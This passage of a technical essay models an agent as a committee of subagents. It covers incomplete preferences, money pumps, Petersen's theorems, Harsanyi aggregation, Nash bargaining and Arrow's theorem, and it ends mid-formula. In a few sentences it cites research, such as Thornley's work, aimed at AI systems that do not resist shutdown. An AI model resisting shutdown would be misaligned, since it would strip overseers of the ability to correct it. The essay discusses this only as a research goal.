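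Soares and Wentworth had already argued about the same problem in markets. In Wentworth's example, Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms. If $p$ and $m$ are the amounts a trader owns, their utilities are

$$U_A = \log_{10} p + \log_{100} m, \qquad U_B = \log_{100} p + \log_{10} m.$$

An outsider offers 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms when the market price is three peppers per mushroom. If Alice owns 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms and Bob owns almost nothing, the market takes the offer. If Bob owns 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms and Alice owns almost nothing, the market refuses it. The price is the same in both cases, so the market's response depends on who owns what, which is a hidden state.

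Soares replied that we should then describe the market's preferences over who owns what, rather than over total quantities. Wentworth responded with two trades that the market would still refuse. In the first, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice blocks the first and Bob blocks the second, although the two together would give Alice two more peppers and leave Bob with what he had. Soares answered that sensible traders would accept both, and Alice would give Bob one of the peppers.

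Even if the subagents couldn't pay each other, they could agree on a policy in advance. Suppose a fair coin flip determines which of two subagents can gain $1 million at a cost of $1 to the other. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever trade comes up, each expects to gain $499,999.50. But once the coin has landed, the one who would lose $1 would want to veto the trade.

This deal conflicts with Negative Dominance, a principle that *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) defends. The principle allows a preference for one lottery over another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. For a committee with vetoes, neither result of the coin toss is better than no trade, since each costs someone a dollar. Yet both members want the coin toss. The paper proves that Negative Dominance is incompatible with the independence axiom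 when preferences have gaps over a rich enough set of options, and takes this as a reason to explore theories without independence. Dropping independence to keep Negative Dominance would remove the committee's preference for the deal. But with $1 million at stake, it is hard to see why Alice and Bob should mind violating the principle.

The pizza contract satisfies Negative Dominance, because pepperoni is better than mushroom, but the case for it depends on a related dispute. When the offers are equally likely, the contract and the vetoes lead to different pizzas in only two cases: the contract gives anchovy where the vetoes give mushroom, and pepperoni where they give anchovy. The committee has a gap in both cases, so the vetoes never leave it with a pizza it likes less than the one the contract would have given. According to a principle called Statewise Maximality, the committee is therefore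 permitted not to prefer the contract. Stochastic Dominance instead compares the overall chances of getting each pizza, and requires the committee to prefer the contract. Tomi Francis and Johan Gustafsson argue for Stochastic Dominance in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Their view is easier to defend when there really are two members, each of whom expects to gain. The dispute matters more for one person with a gap, who has no members to make the deal.

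### Is the veto rule to blame?

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who hopes to use preference gaps to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down, replied that the veto rule is at fault, not the gaps. Under that rule, the agent judges each swap as if it were the last. Under Thornley's alternative, the Caprice rule, the agent compares whole sequences of trades. It may not choose a sequence if another available one ends with something at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one. It may choose arbitrarily among the remaining sequences.

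Ingrid can stay at the bank, move to the museum and remain there, or move to the museum and then return to the bank for $500 more. The last plan is better for the pay subagent than staying at the bank and just as good for the interest subagent, so the Caprice rule forbids staying at the bank. It allows either of the other plans because she has a gap between the museum and the better-paid bank job. She can get the raise without a contract and without forming a preference between those two jobs.

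The rule also stops her from losing a dollar by switching from the improved bank offer to the museum and then to the original bank offer. It implies that she should never settle for anything worse than an option she has already turned down.

Thornley argues that this policy never requires her to choose an option she likes less, provided that her preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. She turns down A to reach a choice between B and C only if at least one of them is no worse than A. If B is worse than A, the policy requires her to take C. C can't be worse than B, because it would then be worse than A too, and she would have had no reason to turn down A. So the policy only settles choices that her preferences leave open. The professor with cyclic preferences, by contrast, must at some point pick the contract she likes less if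 she is to escape the dean by sticking to a plan.

Gustafsson would still object. His *Money-Pump Arguments* assumes that what is rational at any point depends only on what can still happen, a principle called Decision-Tree Separability. Ingrid's two-step plan violates it if she refuses the plain bank job only because she once had a better one. If she had arrived at the museum by another route, she could have accepted the bank job. The money pump against gaps depends mainly on whether this is a flaw. Taking the past into account leaves her no worse off by her own standards, so it is hard to call it irrational for exposing her to loss.

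Wentworth and Lorell also replied that real agents don't know what they will be offered. Thornley answers by treating an uncertain offer as part of a lottery. Suppose David and John have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and there is a probability $r$ that someone will later offer them pepperoni for the anchovy. The plan to swap now and accept pepperoni if it is offered is worth $3 - r$ to David and $1 + 2r$ to John, while mushroom is worth 1 to David and 2 to John. When $r$ is 0.6, both prefer the plan, so the Caprice rule forbids keeping mushroom. When $r$ is 0.4, John prefers mushroom, so the committee has a gap and may do either. It might later regret keeping mushroom, but it didn't prefer the plan when it chose.

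An agent that doesn't look ahead can still miss gains, but it doesn't know that it has missed them, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Thornley concludes that the contract argument needs a combination of foresight beforehand and short-sightedness afterwards. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this, and suggest that a designer or natural selection might supply the foresight. Thornley points out that even then, committing in advance helps only if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose a short-sighted agent has to choose between A and B. There is a 50% chance that choosing A means missing an improved A; otherwise, choosing B means missing an improved B. The agent will then miss an improvement half the time whichever it chooses. If the chances are 60% for A and 40% for B, always choosing B cuts the failures to 40%, while looking ahead could eliminate them.

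### Petersen's theorems

Sami Petersen developed this reply into a set of theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). The theorems build on Strong Maximality, a choice rule that Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent eliminates every option that is worse than another, then any option it considers exactly as good as one it has eliminated. Suppose it prefers A to B, considers B exactly as good as C, and has no preference between A and C. Eliminating only the worse option, B, would leave A and C, but Strong Maximality also eliminates C because it is exactly as good as B.

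These preferences aren't transitive, since transitivity would make A better than C. Bradley requires only Suzumura consistency, which forbids any cycle of "at least as good as" that contains a strict preference. Strong Maximality always leaves the agent something to choose if and only if the agent's preferences meet this condition.

Over time, Strong Maximality alone isn't enough. Once Ingrid has moved from the bank to the museum, her old job with the extra dollar is no longer available, so nothing rules out the bank job without it. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, therefore has two conditions. The agent may follow a plan only if:

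- the plan is strongly maximal among the plans still available; and
- no other plan that meets the first condition was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

At the start, Ingrid could reasonably have chosen the museum but not the plain bank job. The second condition therefore keeps her at the museum.

Petersen proves results for agents that plan in different ways, all with Suzumura-consistent preferences.

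| How the agent chooses | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | Strong Maximality | With known outcomes, its preferences never force it into a sure loss, but it may still wander into one |
| Naively, picking the best-looking plan at each step | Dynamic Strong Maximality | With known outcomes, it reaches only outcomes that were strongly maximal at the start, and can reach any of them |
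| By predicting its own later choices | Strong Maximality | It may accept losses or pass up gains |
| By predicting its own later choices | Dynamic Strong Maximality | It avoids both, even when outcomes are uncertain |

The naive planner's plans also remain acceptable under uncertainty if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The proofs under uncertainty assume that the agent's preferences stay the same and that it has a single set of probabilities, although it may have many utility functions. An agent that chooses a plan at the start and sticks to it also follows an acceptable plan, almost by definition. So Petersen refutes the claim that gaps in preferences by themselves make an agent follow dominated plans, which are worse for it than another available plan.

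It's less clear that the gaps survive. Suppose Ingrid takes the museum job over the bank's offer, and the bank then surprises her with another offer at a lower salary. She has no preference between this new offer and the museum job. But she must refuse it under Petersen's rule for unexpected options, because she has already turned down a better version. An observer would see her reliably choose the museum job and might think she preferred it.

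Petersen proves that this has limits. In problems without chance events, unexpected choices never close a gap as long as they bring no new outcomes. If new outcomes appear, the agent can still choose freely between options it can't compare, provided that nothing it has preferences over is better than any of them. Suppose also that the options divide into classes, and that two options are comparable only if they belong to the same class, and always comparable if they do. Then the best options in each class always remain open, so the agent keeps at least as many free options as there are classes.

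This last guarantee covers few of the committees discussed above. It requires comparability to be transitive, meaning that if A is comparable with B, and B with C, then A must be comparable with C. David and John's committee fails this requirement because it can compare cheese with both pepperoni and anchovy, but can't compare pepperoni with anchovy. Transitivity also fails whenever some option is bad for every member. The guarantee suits an agent with several entirely separate kinds of outcome better than one that weighs pay against interest.

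### Does the committee complete its preferences anyway?

Wentworth objected that under Petersen's proposal the agent still completes its preferences, but does so at the beginning. It picks one of several acceptable plans, and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. A similar complaint about the Caprice rule is that the agent fills each gap in its preferences when a choice comes up, and so completes them a little at a time.

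In the pizza case with equally likely offers, suppose David and John apply the Caprice rule to whole policies before they get their first pizza. The rule then forbids them to keep both vetoes, because the contract gives each of them 20/9 instead of 19/9. But it doesn't require the contract. If only John gives up his veto, David gets 21/9 and John 18/9, and if only David does, these figures are reversed. None of these three policies, including the contract, is better for both members than another, so the committee may choose any of them. Each also maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, so once the committee has chosen, its behaviour doesn't show that it could have chosen differently. If they wait until the first pizza has arrived to apply the rule, they may keep both vetoes, because each remaining choice then involves a gap.

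Petersen replies that an agent's preferences may not require the choice it makes. An agent that chooses B over an improved A today may choose the improved A from the same menu tomorrow. Thornley gives the example of an agent that swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then refuses an improved B. If each swap reflects a preference between the two options, no complete preferences fit, because the first two swaps would make A and B equally good, and the agent should then want the improved B. However, an agent that wanted to end up with A could also behave like this, since it need not take the shortest route.

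A better test is whether the agent will give something up to change the probabilities of outcomes. Suppose it won't give up anything to shift probability from A to B or back, or from A to an improved B or back. An expected-utility maximiser that refused all these trades would have to value A the same as both versions of B, which is impossible if it prefers the improved one. If the agent keeps refusing, its gap is real, whatever it chose last time. Thornley's approach to shutdown needs this pattern, and *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) still relies on an agent with preferences only between courses of events of the same length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that technical solutions to that problem sacrifice a lot of performance, which suggests that gaps might reduce performance even for an agent that never follows a dominated plan.

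### When no deal is possible

The contract also works only if the members can leave the middle option. One objection imagines that John is in prison and David is dead. Both would rather have John free, but they have no agreed preference between outcomes where only John is alive and outcomes where only David is. The contract would take them from John in prison, through John dead and David alive, to John free and David dead. The second step is impossible. In the proof, this means the chance of an offer to exchange C for B is zero, so the members have no gain to share. Agreements about the future might restore some of this gain, for instance if John and David can bargain while both are alive over who will die tomorrow. But many of the choices that people find hardest to rank, such as whether to have children, are largely irreversible.

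Some refusals to swap may also express what a person values. Before having a child, someone may have no preference among the children they could have. Afterwards, they would refuse to exchange their child for an equally promising one plus a small sum of money. A committee could represent this refusal as a veto, but telling the parent to give up the veto in advance would be poor advice. It seems more natural to say that the child's arrival changed what the parent wants.

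Members with different beliefs may be unable to agree even when every swap is reversible. Suppose David expects the next offer to be pepperoni with probability 0.7 and anchovy with probability 0.2, while John expects the reverse. Each thinks the swap he dislikes is more likely. If John gives up his veto with probability $x$ and David gives up his with probability $y$, David gains only if $0.4x > 0.7y$, and John only if $0.4y > 0.7x$. No values of $x$ and $y$ satisfy both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a bet might help. John could pay David if pepperoni is offered, and David could pay John if anchovy is. Each would expect to profit from the bet and would be insured against the swap he dislikes.

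Private information can also prevent a deal. A buyer and a seller who each hide what a good is worth to them can't always complete a beneficial trade without an outside subsidy (the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem). Subagents may face the same problem if they can hide how much they care about something. Drawing up and enforcing a contract could also take more effort than the gain is worth.

Soares's argument was about agents clever enough to find such deals. Both he and Wentworth accepted that many existing systems are better at avoiding money pumps than at taking sure gains, and a person could easily be one of them. Ingrid's behaviour should show whether she is. If someone explains that working at the museum for a while would lead to a better-paid job at the bank and she still stays where she is, short-sighted vetoes describe her well, provided that the move itself would be little burden to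 her. If she leaves, her committee is choosing between whole plans, and we can no longer predict what she will do from her refusal to make either swap on its own.

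## Which rule should combine the subagents, and who sets the weights?

A committee that chooses between whole plans has to pick one of the many Pareto-optimal ones, usually by maximising a weighted sum of its subagents' utilities. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to rule out any other method.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, prove a version with three premises:

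- every member satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions;
- the committee as a whole satisfies them too;
- if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the committee (Pareto indifference).

The committee's utility function must then have the form

$$u_*(a) = \lambda_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\, u_i(a).$$

These premises alone allow negative weights. If the committee also prefers any option that some member prefers and no member opposes, we can choose weights that are all positive.

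Ingrid's pizza committee shows why the theorem holds. One coin toss decides between pepperoni and mushroom, and another decides between a pizza with both toppings and a plain one. Each topping subagent has a 50% chance of getting its topping in either toss, so both subagents are indifferent between the tosses, and the committee must be too. The committee's utilities for the pizza with both toppings and the plain one must therefore have the same sum as its utilities for pepperoni and mushroom. If plain is worth 0, the pizza with both toppings is worth as much as the two single-topping pizzas together, which makes the committee's utility a weighted sum. In the general proof, Peitler and Schlag fit the weights on a few options and use indifferences like this one to work out the rest.

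The example also shows how someone might reject the third premise. The toss between pepperoni and mushroom always pleases exactly one subagent, while the other toss pleases both or neither. If Ingrid prefers the first because it never leaves her with a plain pizza, no weighted sum of the two utilities can represent her preferences. But *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a committee that nearly respects unanimity has a utility function close to a weighted sum.

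### The geometry of the frontier

We can reach the same conclusion with a graph that shows each plan as a point, with one member's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. If Ingrid can choose between any two plans by flipping a coin of any bias, she can reach every point on the line segment between them, so the attainable points form a convex set.

No attainable point lies above and to the right of a Pareto-optimal point. The attainable set therefore doesn't overlap the region that both members would prefer to that point. Both sets are convex, so a straight line through the point separates them. The line has the equation $w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 = k$. Neither weight is negative, because otherwise the line would cut through the region both members prefer. Every attainable point lies on or below the line, so the plan at the Pareto-optimal point maximises the weighted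 sum.

The argument depends on being able to choose between plans by chance. Suppose three plans give the members utilities of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Without coin tosses, the third plan is Pareto-optimal, but no weights give it the highest weighted sum. If the weights add up to 1, it scores 4, and the better of the other two scores at least 5. A fair coin toss between the first two plans gives each member an expected utility of 5, so if tosses are allowed, the third plan is no longer Pareto-optimal.

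So if the members share their beliefs and the weights stay fixed, the committee is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser and explains none of Ingrid's inconsistencies. To explain what she does, we need a committee that breaks one of these conditions. Its weights might change with the occasion or with the evidence, or it might not use a weighted sum at all. (Members with different beliefs can also favour the same plan for incompatible reasons, a problem that Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, discuss as spurious unanimity.)

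Another way out is to let the committee itself have preference gaps. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, describe a result by Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon in which the committee has a set of utility functions, each a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In the earlier example, the bank job scored 9 for pay and 4 for interest, and the museum job 5 and 8, so the bank wins whenever pay has more than half the weight. If Ingrid's weight on pay can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, she has a gap between the jobs. If it can be anything from 0.55 to 0.65, she prefers the bank. The unanimity rule is the extreme case in which every weight from 0 to 1 is allowed.

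### Finding a common scale

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, and equal weights mean nothing until the subagents' utilities have a common scale. Each subagent's unit is arbitrary, so we can multiply the pay subagent's utilities by ten, and an equal-weight sum then favours the bank by 94 to 58. Choices don't determine the weights either, because they reveal only how much each subagent's utility contributes to the total, and we can divide that contribution between weight and scale however we like.

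A common solution is to give each member's worst option a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1, and then add the members' utilities for each option. Peitler and Schlag show that this rule follows from a few conditions, including that the members' identities don't matter. But we still have to decide which options to include. If we use only the jobs on offer, adding a job that Ingrid would never take can change her choice.

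| Jobs on offer | Bank | Museum |
|---|---|---|
| Bank and museum | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Also an unpaid internship (pay 0, interest 8) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.56 + 1 = 1.56 |
| Also a duller job at the bank's salary (pay 9, interest 0) | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The internship widens the range of pay on the menu, so the difference in pay between the bank and the museum counts for less. The dull job widens the range of interest, so their difference in interest counts for less. A committee with fixed utilities can therefore make choices that depend on the menu, because the menu changes the subagents' effective weights.

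Peitler and Schlag instead propose scaling over every possible option, whether or not it is on offer. This stops the ranking from depending on which jobs are on offer, but makes it depend on how the members feel about jobs nobody has offered and on which jobs count as possible.

Equal treatment is also harder to justify for subagents than for citizens. It would count a passing craving as much as a lifelong ambition. And if the modeller splits the pay subagent into one for salary and one for pensions, money may count twice as much. As with the pizza committees, the same choices can fit different lists of members, so the number of votes for money may be the modeller's decision rather than a fact about Ingrid.

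### Bargaining instead of adding

John Nash's bargaining solution doesn't depend on the scale of each member's utilities. It picks the plan with the largest product of the members' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each member gets if they can't agree. Multiplying one member's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the choice stays the same.

The sum and the product can disagree. Suppose Ingrid has ten free hours, and a rest subagent and a painting subagent have to divide them. If she spends a fraction $a$ of the day painting, their utilities are

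$$u_{\text{rest}} = 1-a, \qquad u_{\text{paint}} = a^{2/5}.$$

The functions come from Peitler and Schlag, but the story is invented. Both utilities run from 0 to 1, and both members get 0 if they fail to agree. The sum of the utilities is largest when $a^{3/5} = 2/5$, and their product is largest when $a = 2/7$.

| Rule | Hours of painting | Rest subagent | Painting subagent | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
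| Largest sum | 2.2 | 0.783 | 0.543 | 1.326 | 0.425 |
| Largest product | 2.9 | 0.714 | 0.606 | 1.320 | 0.433 |

The product rule gives painting more time because it depends on proportional changes in utility. Increasing painting time from 2.2 to 2.9 hours lowers the rest subagent's utility by about 9% and raises the painting subagent's by about 12%.

The plan with the largest product is Pareto-optimal, so it also maximises some weighted sum. Here the weights are about 0.46 for rest and 0.54 for painting, inversely proportional to the members' gains. An observer couldn't tell the two rules apart from this day alone, but could over many days, because the product rule implies new weights whenever the available plans change. If the members instead bargain once over a policy for their whole life and keep to it, a single set of weights usually fits everything they do.

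Bargaining power now comes from the disagreement point. Suppose that when the subagents can't agree, Ingrid spends the day half-resting on the sofa, which is worth 0.5 to the rest subagent and nothing to the other. The Nash solution then falls from 2.9 hours of painting to 1.4. A subagent gets more of what it wants if it does well when there is no agreement, so to apply the model to a real person we need to know what she does when she can't decide.

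### Geometric rationality

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant builds a broader theory of choice, called geometric rationality, on products of this kind. In place of the weighted sum, the committee maximises a weighted geometric average,

$$\prod_i u_i^{w_i} = \exp\Big(\sum_i w_i \log u_i\Big),$$

where each $u_i$ is a member's expected utility, measured from a suitable zero. A plan that leaves any member at zero scores zero, however much the others gain.

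The theory does not satisfy the independence axiom. Suppose Ingrid can take one holiday, by the sea or in the mountains, and one of her subagents cares only about the sea and the other only about the mountains. Either destination leaves one subagent with nothing, so it scores 0. A fair coin toss gives both an expected utility of 0.5, so the committee strictly prefers the toss to either holiday. Independence rules this out. Half of the toss is the sea, so if the toss is better than the sea, the mountains must be better than the sea. By the same reasoning, the sea must be better than the mountains. Peitler and Schlag use this argument to prove that no ranking that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions can always agree with Nash's solution.

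A preference for fair tosses seems reasonable when there are two parties to be fair to. But if the coin comes up sea, a committee that applies the rule afresh will want to toss again, and so will never settle on a holiday. Garrabrant answers that rational agents should be able to keep to agreements about fairness, including ones they would have made given the chance. This is a form of resolute choice, and critics can object as before that it makes Ingrid act on a bargain instead of her present preferences. The reply to them is stronger here than it was for the pension, because the losing subagent had its chance in the toss and neither subagent's wishes have changed.

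### Voting inside one head

Majority voting needs no scale, but it can produce cycles like the professor's. May argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) that utility theory does not even approximately describe many people's preferences. In May's best-known experiment, 62 college students chose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

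| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

x beats y on two of the three criteria, y beats z on two, and z beats x on two. Seventeen students chose in this cycle, and none chose in the reverse one. The other 45 had transitive preferences. If every student had weighted the criteria equally and followed the majority, all 62 would have cycled, so at most 17 chose this way.

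Even the 17 students who cycled may not have been using majority rule. A student who picked one criterion at random for each choice and followed it would prefer x to y, y to z and z to x with probability 2/3 each, and so would complete the cycle 8 times in 27, or about 30% of the time. The reverse cycle would come up once in 27. This is a changing-preference model without a committee, and its 30% is close to the 27% of students who cycled. It fits the separate choices less well, since it predicts that about 41 students would prefer y to z, and 57 did. A student with a stable majority rule should repeat the same cycle, but one round of choices can't show whether the students would.

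Risk can also make majority preferences cyclic. *Implicit Intransitivity Under Majority Rule with Mixed Motions* gives examples in which a majority ranks the options without a cycle until lotteries between them are added.

### Does Arrow's theorem apply to a single mind?

Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Endriss and Grandi (2016), in *Graph Aggregation*, state his theorem for a rule that ranks three or more options and meets these conditions:

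- the committee's ranking is complete and transitive whatever the members' rankings are;
- the committee finds A at least as good as B if all the members do, and doesn't if none do;
- its verdict on A and B depends only on how each member ranks A against B (independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different condition from independence over lotteries).

The only such rules are dictatorships, in which the committee copies one member.

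Suppose a committee has three subagents, and any two of them can decide a comparison. Subagents 1 and 2 find A at least as good as B, subagents 2 and 3 find B at least as good as C, and only subagent 2 finds A at least as good as C. The committee accepts the first two comparisons, so by transitivity it must also accept the third, which only subagent 2 supports. In general, if two coalitions can each decide, their overlap must be able to decide too. Taking overlaps repeatedly leaves a smallest deciding group, whose members all have to agree. Completeness then reduces this group to one member, because when two sides disagree, one of them has to win.

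Endriss and Grandi also show that if we keep transitivity but drop completeness, the smallest group can have several members, each with a veto. So if a committee decides pair by pair and avoids cycles whatever its members want, the only alternative to a dictator is to give vetoes to some members or, as the unanimity rule does, to all of them.

The theorem constrains a mind less than a parliament. A dictator among subagents wrongs nobody, though the other members then add nothing to the model. Arrow also requires the rule to handle every possible set of rankings, whereas a fixed committee has only one. If Ingrid's subagents agree enough, majority voting may never produce a cycle. Even with one set of rankings, though, Arrow's result still holds if the rule treats all options alike and her options are so varied that every possible combination of the subagents' rankings over three options occurs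 somewhere among them.

Arrow's least defensible condition is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because it excludes information about how much each member cares. Peitler and Schlag retell an example in which four of five children prefer option x, which gives them 1,001 toys, to option y, which gives them 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only y would cure. A rule based only on who prefers which option must treat this like any other four-to-one vote. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) calls imposing the condition "an unfortunate idea" and blames it on logical positivism's influence on economics. Comparing the strength of different strangers' preferences is difficult, but a single brain might well compare its own competing wants on a common scale. If it does, Arrow's theorem isn't an obstacle, and we can return to a weighted sum.

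### Ngo's coalitions

Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI to do independent research on theories of agency, thinks this conclusion is too hasty. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and value every slice equally. If they merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, it will give all the cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or be indifferent between every way of dividing it. If it is indifferent, the smallest incentive can make it give everything to one of them. They could toss a coin for the cake, but the loser would then want to break the deal. Alice and Bob might want the merged agent to value fairness between them, but a weighted sum can't represent that preference. Merging is especially risky if they can't foresee every decision the merged agent will face.

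Ngo's other objection is that the merger depends on honest reports. Suppose the committee adds utilities scaled from 0 to 1, and Ingrid's options include a call-centre job that both subagents like least and therefore score 0. The pay subagent gives the bank 1 and the museum 0.5, and the interest subagent gives them 0.6 and 1. The bank wins by 1.6 to 1.5. If the interest subagent falsely reports 0.4 for the bank, the museum wins by 1.5 to 1.4.

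Ngo would therefore have the members bargain over a procedure for making decisions, and choose one that rewards honesty. For example, when two people share a cake, one can cut and the other choose. For a mind, Ngo suggests prediction markets for beliefs, auctions in which subagents bid to carry out their plans, and votes to settle values. One way to vote is by random ballot, which picks each option with a probability equal to its share of the votes, so voters gain nothing by naming anything but their real favourite.

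An earlier post by Ngo, *Coalitional agency*, describes how such a coalition might develop. Goals act as subagents that try to preserve themselves, and they bargain with another goal, which is to make the whole system simpler and more orderly. A goal that gained influence early can keep it, as some of a person's childhood goals do. Ngo admits that it's unclear what would make these bargains binding. One suggestion is that someone who breaks promises made by their past self can hardly expect their future self to keep the promises they make now.

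Readers raised several objections:

- **Waste.** If the procedure leads to a plan off the Pareto frontier, every member would prefer another merger, and the mergers that reach the frontier are weighted sums or coin tosses between them. Ngo replied that the members may be unable to build such a merger without giving one of them power that the others wouldn't trust it with.
- **The cake example.** Alice and Bob might be happy with an all-or-nothing rule. Suppose their money buys twelve slices for whoever is cheaper to supply that day and ten for the other, and each is cheaper half the time. Splitting the money gives each an average of 5.5 slices a day. Giving it all to the cheaper one gives each an average of 6. Ngo's answer was that such deals fall apart once the bargaining is slightly less than ideal.
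- **An empty definition.** Economists can turn any procedure into an honest one by building the members' best lies into it (the revelation principle), so asking for honest procedures may exclude very little.
- **Shared fate.** The parts of one person live or die together, so evolution has given them much stronger reasons to cooperate than separate people have.

The last objection matters most for a model of one person. Ngo's problems arise when members hide what they want and distrust each other's promises, but a model of Ingrid doesn't have to assume that her interest in museums can lie. Some of the argument still applies even if her subagents don't deceive each other. If her deliberation gives more weight to whichever want feels most urgent, wants that feel more urgent than they are will tend to win, and a rule that limits their influence could serve her better than adding up wants by how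 urgent they feel.

### When every member gains from pooling

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when joining a committee benefits all its members. Each member is a probability distribution $P_i$ over outcomes, which describes both what it expects and what it tends to bring about. Its utility for an outcome is $\log P_i$. The committee combines the distributions by logarithmic pooling:

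$$P(o) \propto \prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}.$$

This is the weighted geometric average again, applied to probabilities. A member gains if its expected utility is higher under $P$ than under its own $P_i$.

With two outcomes, two members who differ can't both gain. Suppose they give outcome A probabilities $x_1 < x_2$. The pooled probability lies between these, so it is higher than the first member's and lower than the second's. The first member gains only if it favours A, which requires $x_1 > 1/2$, and the second gains only if it favours the other outcome, which requires $x_2 < 1/2$. These conditions can't both hold, because $x_1 < x_2$.

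With three outcomes, subagents can share a favourite without agreeing on everything. Suppose two of Ingrid's subagents both favour dinner with friends but differ about the other two options, and the committee weights them equally.

| Distribution | Film | Concert | Dinner | Film subagent's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film subagent alone | 16% | 1% | 83% | −0.49 |
| Concert subagent alone | 1% | 16% | 83% | – |
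| Logarithmic pool | 4.4% | 4.4% | 91.2% | −0.45 |
| Simple average | 8.5% | 8.5% | 83% | −0.70 |

By symmetry, the concert subagent's results are the same, so both subagents gain from the logarithmic pool and lose from the average. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging never benefits some members without harming others. Averaging amounts to letting a randomly chosen member decide the outcome. Logarithmic pooling can't always benefit everyone either, since for some sets of members, no positive weights let them all gain.

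A person can also benefit from joining a group while one of their own subagents loses, as when someone with a subagent that wants sleep joins a hard-working team. Splitting a member in two leaves the pool unchanged if the parts combine to form the original and divide its weight between them. This avoids the double counting that threatened Ingrid's pay subagent, but only if we already know the original weight.

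Lee and colleagues designed this measure of benefit for neural networks, which learn by raising the log-probability of their training data, and it suits utility maximisers badly. The film subagent's baseline is to choose at random from its own distribution. A maximiser with the same utilities would choose dinner every time and score −0.19, which no pool could improve on. The theorems therefore apply to subagents that behave like habits or tendencies, each making some outcomes more likely. They don't show that the single-minded maximisers in Harsanyi's theorem would benefit from joining a pool.

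## Why do the weights shift when subagents disagree about facts?

Harsanyi's fixed weights depend on the subagents having the same beliefs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) drops that condition and finds that the weights in a Pareto-optimal plan must then change as evidence comes in. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) develops the same result.

Both papers are about people, companies or countries that share a machine and choose its policy before they switch it on. Treating these owners as the subagents of one mind extends that work. Critch touches on this idea in a single passage, where he suggests that if a person acts on behalf of a mixture of outlooks, a shift towards one set of values might feel like finding the answer to a moral question.

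### The cake bet

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0, and neither cares what colour it is. But Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, and each knows what the other thinks.

If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. The robot could instead give the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice and Bob each value this bet at 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer it to splitting.

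A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet, because once it has seen the cake, the colour doesn't affect how it scores the options. If Alice's weight is $r$ and Bob's is $1-r$, giving the whole cake to Alice scores $30r$, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores $30(1-r)$.

| Alice's weight | What the robot does with any cake | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
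| Below 1/3 | Gives it all to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits it | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives it all to Alice | 30 | 0 |

When Alice's weight is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie, and the robot could use the colour to break the tie. But at 1/3 it never gives Alice more than half the cake, and at 2/3 it never gives Bob more than half, so no fixed weights give both of them 27.

To find weights that work, we have to go back to the moment before the robot sees the cake. The argument with the separating line still applies if we calculate each member's expected utility from that member's own beliefs. Write $A_{red}$ for the utility that a plan gives Alice if the cake is red, and so on. With equal weights, the robot should maximise

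$$0.5\,(0.9A_{red} + 0.1A_{green}) + 0.5\,(0.1B_{red} + 0.9B_{green}).$$

Grouping the terms by colour gives

$$(0.45A_{red} + 0.05B_{red}) + (0.05A_{green} + 0.45B_{green}).$$

The robot's choice for a red cake affects only the first bracket, where Alice's utility has nine times the weight of Bob's. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Alice's weight is above the 2/3 threshold, so the robot gives her the whole cake, which scores 27, compared with 20 for splitting it. If the cake is green, the weights are reversed and the robot gives the whole cake to Bob.

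The starting weights don't have to be equal, since any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 leads to the same bet. But the disagreement has to be large enough. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob only 60% sure of green, a red cake would move equal starting weights to 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would still split the cake. Both would prefer the split, because the bet would be worth only 18 to each.

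### The general rule

Critch and Russell's theorem covers any number of decisions and observations. Each time the machine observes something, it multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member gave to the observation. After rescaling, member $j$'s new weight is

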